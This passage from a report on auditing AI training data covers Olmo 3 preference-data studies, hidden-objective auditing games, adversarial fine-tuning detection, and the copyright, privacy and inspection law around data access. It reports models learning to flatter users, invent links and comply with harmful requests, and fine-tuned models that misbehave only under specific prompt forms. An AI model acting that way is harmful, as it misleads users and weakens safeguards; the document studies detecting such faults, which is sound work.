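The subtraction in the fourth step matters because preferred answers may be longer, and a longer answer gives every feature more chances to respond. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). A variant that grouped pairs by the user's request accounted for 58 per cent.

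That variant revealed a problem very close to the one the auditor worries about. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the model answered a group of nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics questions neutrally before preference training but praised the user afterwards. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, so someone who relied on them would have concluded that preference training had not made the model more sycophantic.

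Another group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. In others, the preferred answer gave links to sources of help on sensitive subjects, and the trained model invented nearly all of its links. In a more serious group, the preferred answer went along with a harmful request, often framed as fiction, while the rejected answer declined. Preference training made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers saw the same effect in two Olmo models and a larger Llama.

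An auditor who could only query the model might have found any of these faults by trying the right prompt, but the data narrowed the search. The data had to be nearly complete, because a group of pairs tied to one kind of request often makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the total. In Dolci that is roughly 260 pairs, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them.

Attempts to repair these faults give some evidence about their causes. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports on a related fault in OLMo 2 7B. Removing the pairs flagged by a simple classifier cut harmful compliance by 63 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78 per cent. In the later study, Bhalla and colleagues restored refusals most consistently by adjusting the training reward. Of the four narrower faults they tried to correct, including the praise for physics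 questions, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement.

The behaviour still grew when the researchers removed the fan fiction pairs from the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar stories among the worked examples from the previous training stage. An auditor who received only the preference data would have found a contributing cause and missed a bigger one.

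Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, since it is building the technique into a product. But the data is public, so anyone can check the results.

### Behaviours that no small set of examples explains

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee report much less success with Olmo 3's worked examples. They trained an early version of the 7-billion-weight model on about 25,000 of them and picked seven behaviours that appeared, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including influence functions and a language model that read each one. Then they removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained the model.

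For most of the behaviours, removing the training examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such wording just as often after the 10 per cent that seemed most responsible were removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours. The exception was refusal, which filtering did affect.

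The ranking methods worked to differing degrees in a test with 6,000 harmful examples mixed into 6,000 harmless ones. The language model found 97 per cent of the harmful examples, and removing those it selected eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. Influence functions did only slightly better than chance at reducing it.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's habits in the intermediate stage of training, which includes material much like the later examples. If so, almost any training as an assistant would bring those habits out together. Their experiment used 1 per cent of the examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a full training run might give different results. Still, like Goodfire, they could trace refusals to particular examples but had trouble with diffuse or overlapping habits.

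Counting examples has a similar weakness. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the subjects in an OLMo model's post-training data with the resulting changes to its weights. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the data, but the method found no corresponding change. It may have missed some changes, but the paper suggests that a subject's presence in the data may not be enough to alter a model. In the flattery case, a count would establish what the ratings rewarded, but the auditor would still have to test whether the model had learned it.

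Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to make tracing easier by planning for it from the start. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts and built Steerling-8B, a model whose predictions pass through those concepts. For any output, the system can show which concepts contributed and retrieve similar training data. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average for comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, the retrieved text did not necessarily cause the output, and an auditor would still need permission to see it.

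### Do auditors with the data succeed more often?

In 2025 Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran a game to test whether teams could uncover a model's hidden objective. The organisers had trained the model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during reinforcement learning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective, using sparse autoencoder features among other tools. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not.

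The successful auditors had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show how much each contributed. They might have succeeded with the features alone, or by searching the data alone.

A study of fine-tuning separates the two better. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and customers can use this to weaken the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 inspect eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, 20 times each, with different sets of tools. Claude gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

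| What the auditing agent could use | Harmful models caught, at 1% false alarms | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| A standard test of harmful answers | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Data and queries | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| Data, queries and the standard test | 35.6% | 0.85 |
| Data, queries and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 0.87 |
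| All of the last row, plus a summary of the dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.81 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. By this measure, reading the training data helped the agent far more than querying the models did. Much of the benefit came from seeing what to try next. Several harmful models misbehaved only when a prompt took a particular form, which the agent could work out from the training examples. Reading a few examples helped less when each one looked innocent or when the harmful ones were rare.

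The percentages in the middle column are uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means a single mistake. The experiment also made the data easier to use, because the agent knew that any fault must come from one fairly small file. An auditor of a commercial assistant would have to search data from several stages of training, and all of the pretraining data might be relevant. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that training data can help an auditor who already has some access to the model.

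Both experiments rely on faults that researchers planted, and the results depend on how they planted them. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four techniques for reading a model's internal activity gave very different results depending on the training method. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original preference data. This is closer to how a real fault would arise than a separate round of training on the quirk alone. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

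Tools that find a planted objective may therefore do less well on a fault that arose by accident. Szablewski and colleagues did not test searches of the training data, but the same problem seems likely there, because a file devoted to submarines is much easier to notice than mentions of submarines scattered among ordinary preference pairs.

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a broader set of planted faults, with 14 hidden behaviours across 56 models made in several ways. An automated investigator examines the models with different tools, from plain prompting to interpretability methods, so researchers can measure what each tool adds. The release includes the training data, so researchers could add a search of that data as another tool.

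### When "data" means queries

Goyal and colleagues published a study on 25 November 2026 with a title that could easily mislead. The "data" they examine is the number of queries an auditor may send to a model, and they don't test access to training data.

The researchers ask whether an auditor can make up for limited access to a model with more queries or more computing power. For each combination of the three, they train a small network, called a probe, to carry out the audit, and record the best score from any of their probe designs. They then look for different combinations with equal scores. For example, if 100 queries without internal access do as well as 20 queries with it, an auditor could accept the 100 queries instead. Each score is only a lower limit on what the resources allow, because a better probe might exist.

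The most useful kind of access depended on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The third task was detecting lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit there, and more queries and computing power helped modestly. More access did not always help detect kinds of lies that were absent from the probe's training data.

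Developers could cite the first result as a reason to offer auditors more queries instead of deeper access, and they might be right for simple fairness checks. The result does not extend to training data. With more queries, auditors could measure more precisely how often an assistant flatters its users, but they would not learn which answers received higher ratings in the training data. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend their method to other resources, such as documentation and logs, and training data would be a natural addition.

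### Open models as a test bed

Nearly all the evidence on causes comes from models whose training data anyone can download. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) lists what Goodfire needed from Olmo 3: the individual preferred and rejected answers, copies of the model from intermediate points in training, the training recipes, and a standard set of tests. The data alone would have let Goodfire make predictions, but it needed the recipes and intermediate copies to change one part of the training and compare the result with the official model. Ai2 has an interest in promoting openness, but its list is a useful guide to what auditors would need access to in order to test causes.

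Researchers can also experiment on open models without a commercial developer's approval. They could give the same model to several groups of auditors, provide the training data to only some of the groups, and compare their reports. Auditors might recognise a well-known model and look up its data, so the researchers would have to plant new faults, preferably by altering the original training data, as Szablewski and colleagues did.

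The findings about particular faults are less likely to apply to commercial models, whose preference data comes from other sources. The praise for bad physics in Dolci is a reason to check Claude for the same fault, but auditors would need Anthropic's data to tell whether its ratings reward such praise.

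## What do copyright, privacy and secrecy law allow an auditor to see?

The data that could explain a commercial assistant's flattery belongs to many people or describes them. The legal position depends on whether the developer is keeping the data or the auditor is reading it, copying it or publishing excerpts. Copyright law restricts copying far more than reading, for example, while European data protection law covers reading too. The leading copyright cases concern training, so an auditor has to reason from them by analogy.

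### Copyright in the United States

The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. Reading is not one of these exclusive rights, but a computer copies a file to open it, so an audit that searches billions of documents makes many copies. An auditor without the owners' permission would probably have to rely on the defence of fair use. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work is used, and the effect on the market for it.

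In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to AI training and disagreed. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case that authors had brought against the developer of Claude. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from collections called Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. It had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown the paper away. Its engineers trained different models on different selections from this library. Alsup judged each use separately and ruled that training was fair use, because a model that writes new text serves a very different purpose from the books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy merely replaced a paper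 one. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even though some of them were used for training.

On this approach, a court would judge an audit as a separate use. Part of Alsup's reasoning suggests that an inspection on the developer's own computers, under strict controls, should be easier to defend than sending the auditor copies on a hard drive. He found no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold its scans outside the company, which would change if an auditor took copies away. He also contrasted Anthropic's library, which had no internal controls on access, with the Google Books project, in which Google and the university libraries secured their copies through technical measures and contracts.

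Chhabria gave most weight to the effect on the market. He thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing books and articles. Meta won only because the thirteen authors who sued it had presented no evidence of such harm, and the ruling binds nobody else. This reasoning favours auditors, since a report on a model's flattery won't replace sales of a novel. Authors could argue that auditors should pay for a licence, but Chhabria rejected a similar argument about training, holding that authors have no right to a market for licensing their books as training data.

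However, claiming a research purpose is not enough to justify copying. "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose", Anthropic's own lawyer told Alsup, who agreed. Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify downloading pirated copies of books that were on sale. He distinguished cases in which the source could not be bought, such as one in which critics of a cult quoted a training manual available only to trainees bound to secrecy. An auditor can make a similar argument, because the exact text on which a developer trained its model is not for sale.

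The first appeal court to rule on AI training found against the developer. In September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had infringed the copyright in Westlaw, a legal database. Contractors for ROSS had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a judgment, to write questions for training a legal search engine. ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw, and its search engine returned passages from existing judgments without generating text.

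Auditors don't compete with publishers, so the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* does little to weaken the case for audits. Its implications for chatbots are disputed. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use.

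Bigger cases are undecided. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has to rule on whether OpenAI's training was fair use, in a dozen combined lawsuits by authors, The New York Times and others. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties in November 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that OpenAI cites a US government brief in its support. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge heard arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), and called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

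Auditors might still be able to see OpenAI's data if the company lost. Chhabria pointed out that a developer whose fair use defence fails will often have to pay for a licence, and has to stop using the material only if it can't or won't pay.

Publishing excerpts is a smaller problem in the United States than the volume of copying suggests. An audit report that prints ten one-sentence examples of what activates the praise feature, with comments, is close to ordinary criticism. Releasing a searchable sample of a million passages would be much harder to defend. Google Books limited how many snippets of a book each user could see, so users couldn't read the book through its search tool.

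### When a settlement destroys the evidence

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) ended the *Bartz* case. It requires Anthropic to pay at least $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book before costs. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It must certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. It keeps its scans of purchased books.

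Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists the destruction of the files among the protections for authors and denies a request to have AI models deleted as well. The thirty days after that judgment ended on 19 August. Anthropic may still have the files, because a duty to preserve evidence in another lawsuit could postpone the deletion, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals.

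Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any commercially released model. If that is right, the deletion removes none of those models' training data, but it does remove the easiest way to check the statement, which would be to compare the pirated files with the training data. The list of 482,460 titles survives, so an auditor could buy some of the books and search the training data for their text. But a match would not show which copy the text came from, since Anthropic also scanned millions of books that it had bought.

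Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of the pirated collections. An auditor trying to trace a behaviour in an unreleased model trained this way would find some of its training data missing. In the settlement, the authors gave up only claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025, so a copy made for an audit after that date needs its own justification.

Privacy regulators can order deletion too. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had developed with its users' photographs. To stop further use of a dataset without destroying evidence, a court or regulator could instead have a neutral custodian hold a sealed copy. More cheaply, it could make the developer record a cryptographic fingerprint of every file before deleting it. Someone who had the same file could later use the fingerprint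 to confirm that the file had been in the dataset, but the fingerprint alone would not reveal what the file contained.

### Copyright in Europe and Britain

European copyright law uses specific exceptions instead of US-style fair use. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Counting how often flattering answers won and running text through a model to find the passages that activate a feature both fit this definition closely. A person reading a few hundred passages one at a time fits it less well, but reading by itself needs no exception.

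Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, provided they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, stored securely, for research, including to verify results, and a contract cannot take the right away. Universities and non-profit research institutes qualify, but companies that audit for profit generally don't.

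Article 4 is open to anyone, including developers and commercial auditors, but it permits less. Owners can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website, and anyone who makes copies may keep them only as long as the mining requires. A developer that relied on Article 4 for training may therefore have to delete the text once training ends, unless a later audit counts as part of the mining, which the directive doesn't specify.

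Courts have read the research exception fairly generously. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets for training image models, and a photographer sued it for copying one of his pictures. A Hamburg court held in 2024 that building the dataset was scientific research even though companies also train models on it, and an appeal court upheld the outcome in December 2025. Neither exception helps much with pirated books. A developer can give an auditor access to its computers, but it is doubtful whether that counts as lawful access to a work the developer never had the right to hold.

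Britain has a single exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". As in Article 3, a contract cannot override it. The copy must carry an acknowledgement where that is practicable, and passing it to anyone else without the owner's permission infringes copyright.

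Whether a paid audit fits section 29A depends on what the research is for, and the type of organisation doing it matters less. Consider three versions of the praise audit:

- A university team with a public grant examines the ratings and publishes whatever it finds. This fits well.
- A charity does the same work, and the developer covers its costs. The payment alone need not make the research commercial, but the developer's plans for the results might.
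- A consultancy charges a fee for a report that the developer needs in order to sell its assistant to banks. The word "sole" makes this very hard to fit.

An auditor in the third position needs a licence or has to work somewhere else. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place usually governs it. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its London claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. An auditor in London who runs searches on servers in California is mostly making copies in California, under US law.

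The mining exceptions cover analysis, so a European auditor who wants to print excerpts must rely on the separate right to quote for purposes such as criticism or review. That right covers works already lawfully available to the public, and the auditor must name the source where possible and quote no more than the purpose requires. It is poorly suited to unpublished material such as the house style of paid writers, but access to the real training data helps most with naming features when the text is unpublished.

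### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal information even when it is public. It covers information about identifiable living people and treats merely consulting that information as processing, so an auditor needs a legal basis to read a forum post with someone's name in it. Britain has kept largely the same rules.

The likeliest basis for a private auditor is "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how the test works for AI in Opinion 28/2024. There are three steps, and they carry over to an audit without much trouble:

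1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Finding out whether a widely used assistant manipulates people should pass.
2. The processing must be necessary. If a count by a program answers the question, the auditor has no need to read everyone's conversations.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the auditor's. Masked names, a short retention period and the fact that the auditor takes no decisions about anyone all help.

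The second step overlaps with data minimisation, the general duty to use no more personal data than the purpose requires. In the praise audit, a program could count the winning answers across all 150,000 pairs and then show the auditor 200 of them with names and addresses masked. This fits the duty much better than a full download would, and the auditor loses very little.

Letting an auditor see information about health, religion, sexuality or political opinion is harder to justify. The GDPR bans processing such information unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but pretraining text contains many sensitive remarks about third parties who published nothing. Another covers scientific research, which needs a basis in EU or national law. There is no general exception for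 auditors, and this may be the weakest point in the legal case for letting a commercial firm read raw text.

An auditor's legal role depends on who decides why and how to process personal data. A controller makes those decisions, and a processor follows a controller's instructions under a written contract. An audit firm that follows the developer's detailed instructions is a processor. It can rely on the developer's legal basis, but it is hardly independent. An auditor that chooses the questions and methods is a controller and needs its own legal basis. The board's guidelines treat accountancy firms in much the same way.

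In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that masked data, with names replaced by codes, might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling helps more with structured records such as ratings than with free text, where a sentence about a village's only dentist identifies the dentist without a name.

In Opinion 28/2024, the board also says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting information about individuals from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. So an auditor who receives only the weights may still be handling personal data. The board adds that regulators can order a dataset or model erased after unlawful training. European regulators treat letting someone abroad view personal data as a transfer, so an auditor in Boston who looks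 at files stored in Dublin needs one of the GDPR's grounds for sending data outside the EU.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main health privacy rules, under a statute known as HIPAA, bind insurers, most healthcare providers and the firms that handle records for them. HIPAA usually doesn't protect what someone tells a chatbot about their depression. Where it does apply, an auditor can work with records once 18 kinds of identifier have been removed, or once an expert has certified that the risk of identification is very small. Researchers who sign an agreement can also receive a "limited data set", which keeps some of those identifiers.

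For ordinary conversations, the developer's privacy promises matter most, because the FTC treats breaking them as a deceptive practice. A developer that told users it would share their chats only with service providers can probably bring in an auditor as a contractor, but would have more trouble admitting an independent researcher. Some state laws go further, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which generally requires consent before a company shares consumers' health information. The simplest remedy is for developers to mention audits when they ask users for permission to train on their chats.

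### Material that is illegal to possess

A developer's permission does not allow an auditor to hold material that is illegal to possess. The best-known dataset found to contain links to such material is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

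US federal law has no exception for researchers who possess such images, only a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed or reported them. Thiel therefore compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, without ever looking at the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to handle the images, verified matches. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

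An outsider could find the problem because the dataset was public. If it had been closed, only the developer could have run the comparison. The clean-up also limits any later audit, because some of the evidence must be deleted. Nobody should keep the original images to study models trained on them, but a record of how many there were and which fingerprints they matched can remain.

An audit of a model that handles images needs this kind of screening before a person sees anything, because the top-activating examples for some features could include illegal images. Text carries less risk, but possessing it can also be illegal. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the act has expressly listed academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. It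 does not list commercial auditing, although a court could still accept it.

### Trade secrets and licences

Trade secret law is much less of an obstacle to auditors reading training data than developers sometimes suggest. Both US and EU law protect information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement is consistent with those steps, so the information stays protected. Companies routinely share secrets with accountants and lawyers this way.

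The difficulty comes in publishing the findings. Suppose the auditor finds that raters preferred flattering answers 80 per cent of the time. The developer may regard that figure and the ratings behind it as secret, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the auditor from publishing the figure. The parties have to agree before the work starts on what the auditor may publish, because the auditor has little bargaining power afterwards. US law protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and the EU's trade secrets directive protects those who reveal misconduct in the public interest. But a model's flattery isn't obviously a violation of law or misconduct, so these protections may not apply.

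Secrecy can also hurt a developer in court. In *Bartz*, Anthropic withdrew a spreadsheet that showed the make-up of its training mixes, and Judge Alsup treated the gaps in the evidence as a point against the company.

Licences can also restrict an audit, because a publisher that licenses its archive for training can forbid the developer to show it to anyone else. An auditor who knows this and presses for access anyway could face a claim for interfering with a contract. Thomson Reuters also brought a claim of this kind against ROSS. Fair use and section 29A might excuse the copying, but neither obliges the developer to give the auditor access. New licences could include a clause that permits audits under confidentiality. For older licences, the auditor has to ask the publisher for permission, or leave the archive out and say so in the report.

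### Laws that compel disclosure

Most laws on training-data disclosure require developers to describe the data. California's AB 2013 asks for a "high-level summary" covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires public summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab has documented how little detail they give. Neither law gives auditors a right to see the data.

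Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* examines three ways of opening up training data: publishing datasets, publishing summaries and certifying datasets. She finds that current measures are limited by trade secrets, privacy, cost or doubtful effectiveness. Certification is the closest to an audit, since an outside body could vouch for a dataset without releasing it.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The documentation must describe the training data's type, origin, size and main characteristics, and how the developer selected and filtered it. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent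 experts to do so, and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear whether these powers cover the datasets. Article 92 provides for access to the model but doesn't mention training data, whereas Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A developer could argue that the omission from Article 92 is deliberate. The Commission could answer that Article 91 covers any necessary information, and that nobody can tell whether a summary of training data is accurate without looking at the data. On that reading, a demand for samples, counts or search results seems well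 founded, but a demand for the entire dataset looks more doubtful. It would take a dispute to settle the point.

Even a broad reading would help only the Commission and the experts it appoints. They may request no more than they strictly need, and Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. An expert could inspect the ratings used to train a flattering assistant but be unable to publish their contents, so the public might learn only that the Commission had acted.

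Data protection authorities have a clearer power to inspect datasets. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to all the personal data and information they need for their tasks, and to access to the company's premises and equipment. Any large collection of web text contains personal data, so a regulator in Dublin or Paris could in principle inspect it. But because the regulator's task is to enforce data protection, it could investigate whether a developer trained on private messages but would struggle to justify an inquiry into a model's flattery.

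The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders a right of access. Article 40 lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets.

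A chatbot falls under these rules only if the Commission designates it, or if it is part of a designated service. Even then, no one has tested whether a request about sycophancy could extend to training data. Commercial auditors can't use Article 40, but they may be able to get access under Article 37, which requires the same large services to pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises". That audit covers compliance with the Digital Services Act, so the preference data would be relevant only if the service's own risk assessment depended on it.

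Britain is considering something similar for online safety research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to set up a system for researchers to access information held by online services. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025) sets out three options: clearer guidance on existing law, new duties on the services, or an independent intermediary. In one version of the third option, researchers apply to the intermediary for a specific dataset, which the service continues to host. The intermediary accredits the researchers and mediates disputes. The scheme would not cover AI training data as such, but the same arrangement would suit it.

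US law gives independent auditors no right to see a developer's training data, so they need the developer's consent. Agencies such as the FTC can demand documents in an investigation, and people who sue a developer can obtain evidence from it. A statute lets the Census Bureau swear in outsiders to work with its confidential records, but no similar statute covers training data.

### Lawful routes for each act

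With that consent, most of what the praise audit needs is probably lawful, as long as the data stays on the developer's computers and the auditor publishes counts and a few short excerpts. The routes differ by restriction:

| Restriction | Developer keeps the data | Auditor reads it | Auditor copies it | Auditor publishes excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Licence, purchase or fair use; a pirated library is unlawful under *Bartz* | Needs no permission for reading as such | Probably fair use if the copies are temporary and secure | Short passages with comment |
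| EU copyright | Licence, or a mining exception for as long as it lasts | Needs no permission for reading as such | Article 3 for research organisations; Article 4 where owners have not opted out | Quotation from published works |
| UK copyright | Licence | Needs no permission for reading as such | Section 29A for non-commercial research; otherwise a licence, or work on servers abroad | Quotation from published works |
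| GDPR | Legal basis and a limit on storage | Legitimate interests, with masked samples; a specific exception for sensitive data | The same, with strict security | Counts, or passages that identify nobody |
| US health and user data | HIPAA where it applies; otherwise the developer's promises and state law | User consent, or a contract as service provider | De-identified records, or a limited data set under agreement | De-identified passages |
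| Child abuse images | None: report and remove | None: an authorised body checks matches | None | Number of matches only |
| Trade secrets | Reasonable secrecy measures | Confidentiality agreement | Confidentiality agreement that allows it | Results agreed in advance; confidential reports to authorities |
| Licence terms | As the licence allows | Audit clause or the licensor's consent | Audit clause or the licensor's consent | Licensor's consent, or quotation where the contract permits |

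## Who has already been allowed to examine a commercial model's training data?

Authors and newspapers suing over copyright have inspected commercial training data under court-approved rules. Since the summer of 2026, a few evaluation organisations have also worked inside developers' offices by invitation. A judge can force a developer to show its data to the people suing it, but they may use what they find only in court. Invited evaluators can publish some of their findings, but the developer decides how much they see, and training data is only a small part of the agreements so far.

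### Inspection in a lawsuit

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, which in a lawsuit over AI training can include the training data. In September 2024, lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors agreed terms with OpenAI for viewing its training data, the first time the company had let an outside party do so, according to Futurism. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the data would be on a computer without internet or network access at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Visitors would have to show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement and a log. They could take notes but could not copy any training data into them. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California then adopted the terms.

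A later agreement in New York sets out the procedure in much more detail. The New York Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, are suing OpenAI and its long-time backer, Microsoft. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved rules for inspecting Microsoft's data in the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). The rules cover only data used in post-training, because Microsoft says it took no part in the other stages. That restriction matters to the newspapers, but it would suit the auditor of the flattering assistant, who most wants to see the post-training files.

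An inspection works like this:

1. The plaintiffs give five days' notice of a visit and send in the name of each new inspector at least five business days ahead. Inspectors show photo identification, sign a non-disclosure agreement and log the times at which they enter and leave.
2. Microsoft puts the data, as it normally stores it, on a secured laptop in a locked room, and opens the room during office hours. If the plaintiffs ask in advance, Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to let their programs run around the clock for several days.
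3. The laptop comes with tools for viewing and searching. The plaintiffs can have other software installed if they own a licence and supply it seven days ahead, and Microsoft may not refuse unreasonably.
4. Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside. Inspectors write notes on a separate computer. They may not copy training data into the notes, but they may record statistics, such as the number of search hits, and the names of files. At the end of the day they copy the notes to a device while Microsoft supervises.
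5. To use an excerpt in court papers, inspectors save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft has seven business days to hand over a stamped copy or object. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides.

Microsoft may watch the inspectors only from outside the room and only to prevent copying. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access, where the inspectors can talk freely.

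A separate order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025), limits who may learn what the inspectors find. The data is labelled "attorneys' eyes only", so it can be shown to the plaintiffs' outside lawyers, experts who sign an undertaking, and court staff. Each party that receives such material can also name up to five of its own lawyers to see it, provided they have no part in competitive or editorial decisions, including writing, editing and publishing. A newspaper that wins the right to inspect training data may therefore be unable to tell its own reporters what is in it. The Times negotiated an exception that lets four named people, including its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, see some of Microsoft's confidential material.

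### 150 hours of searching

Before Judge Wang approved Microsoft's rules, the newspapers had already lost work while searching OpenAI's training data. OpenAI had given them two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, to search it on. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but the folder structure and many file names were gone, so the results no longer showed where the newspapers' articles appeared in the training data. The lawyers said that a week's work had to be redone and that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

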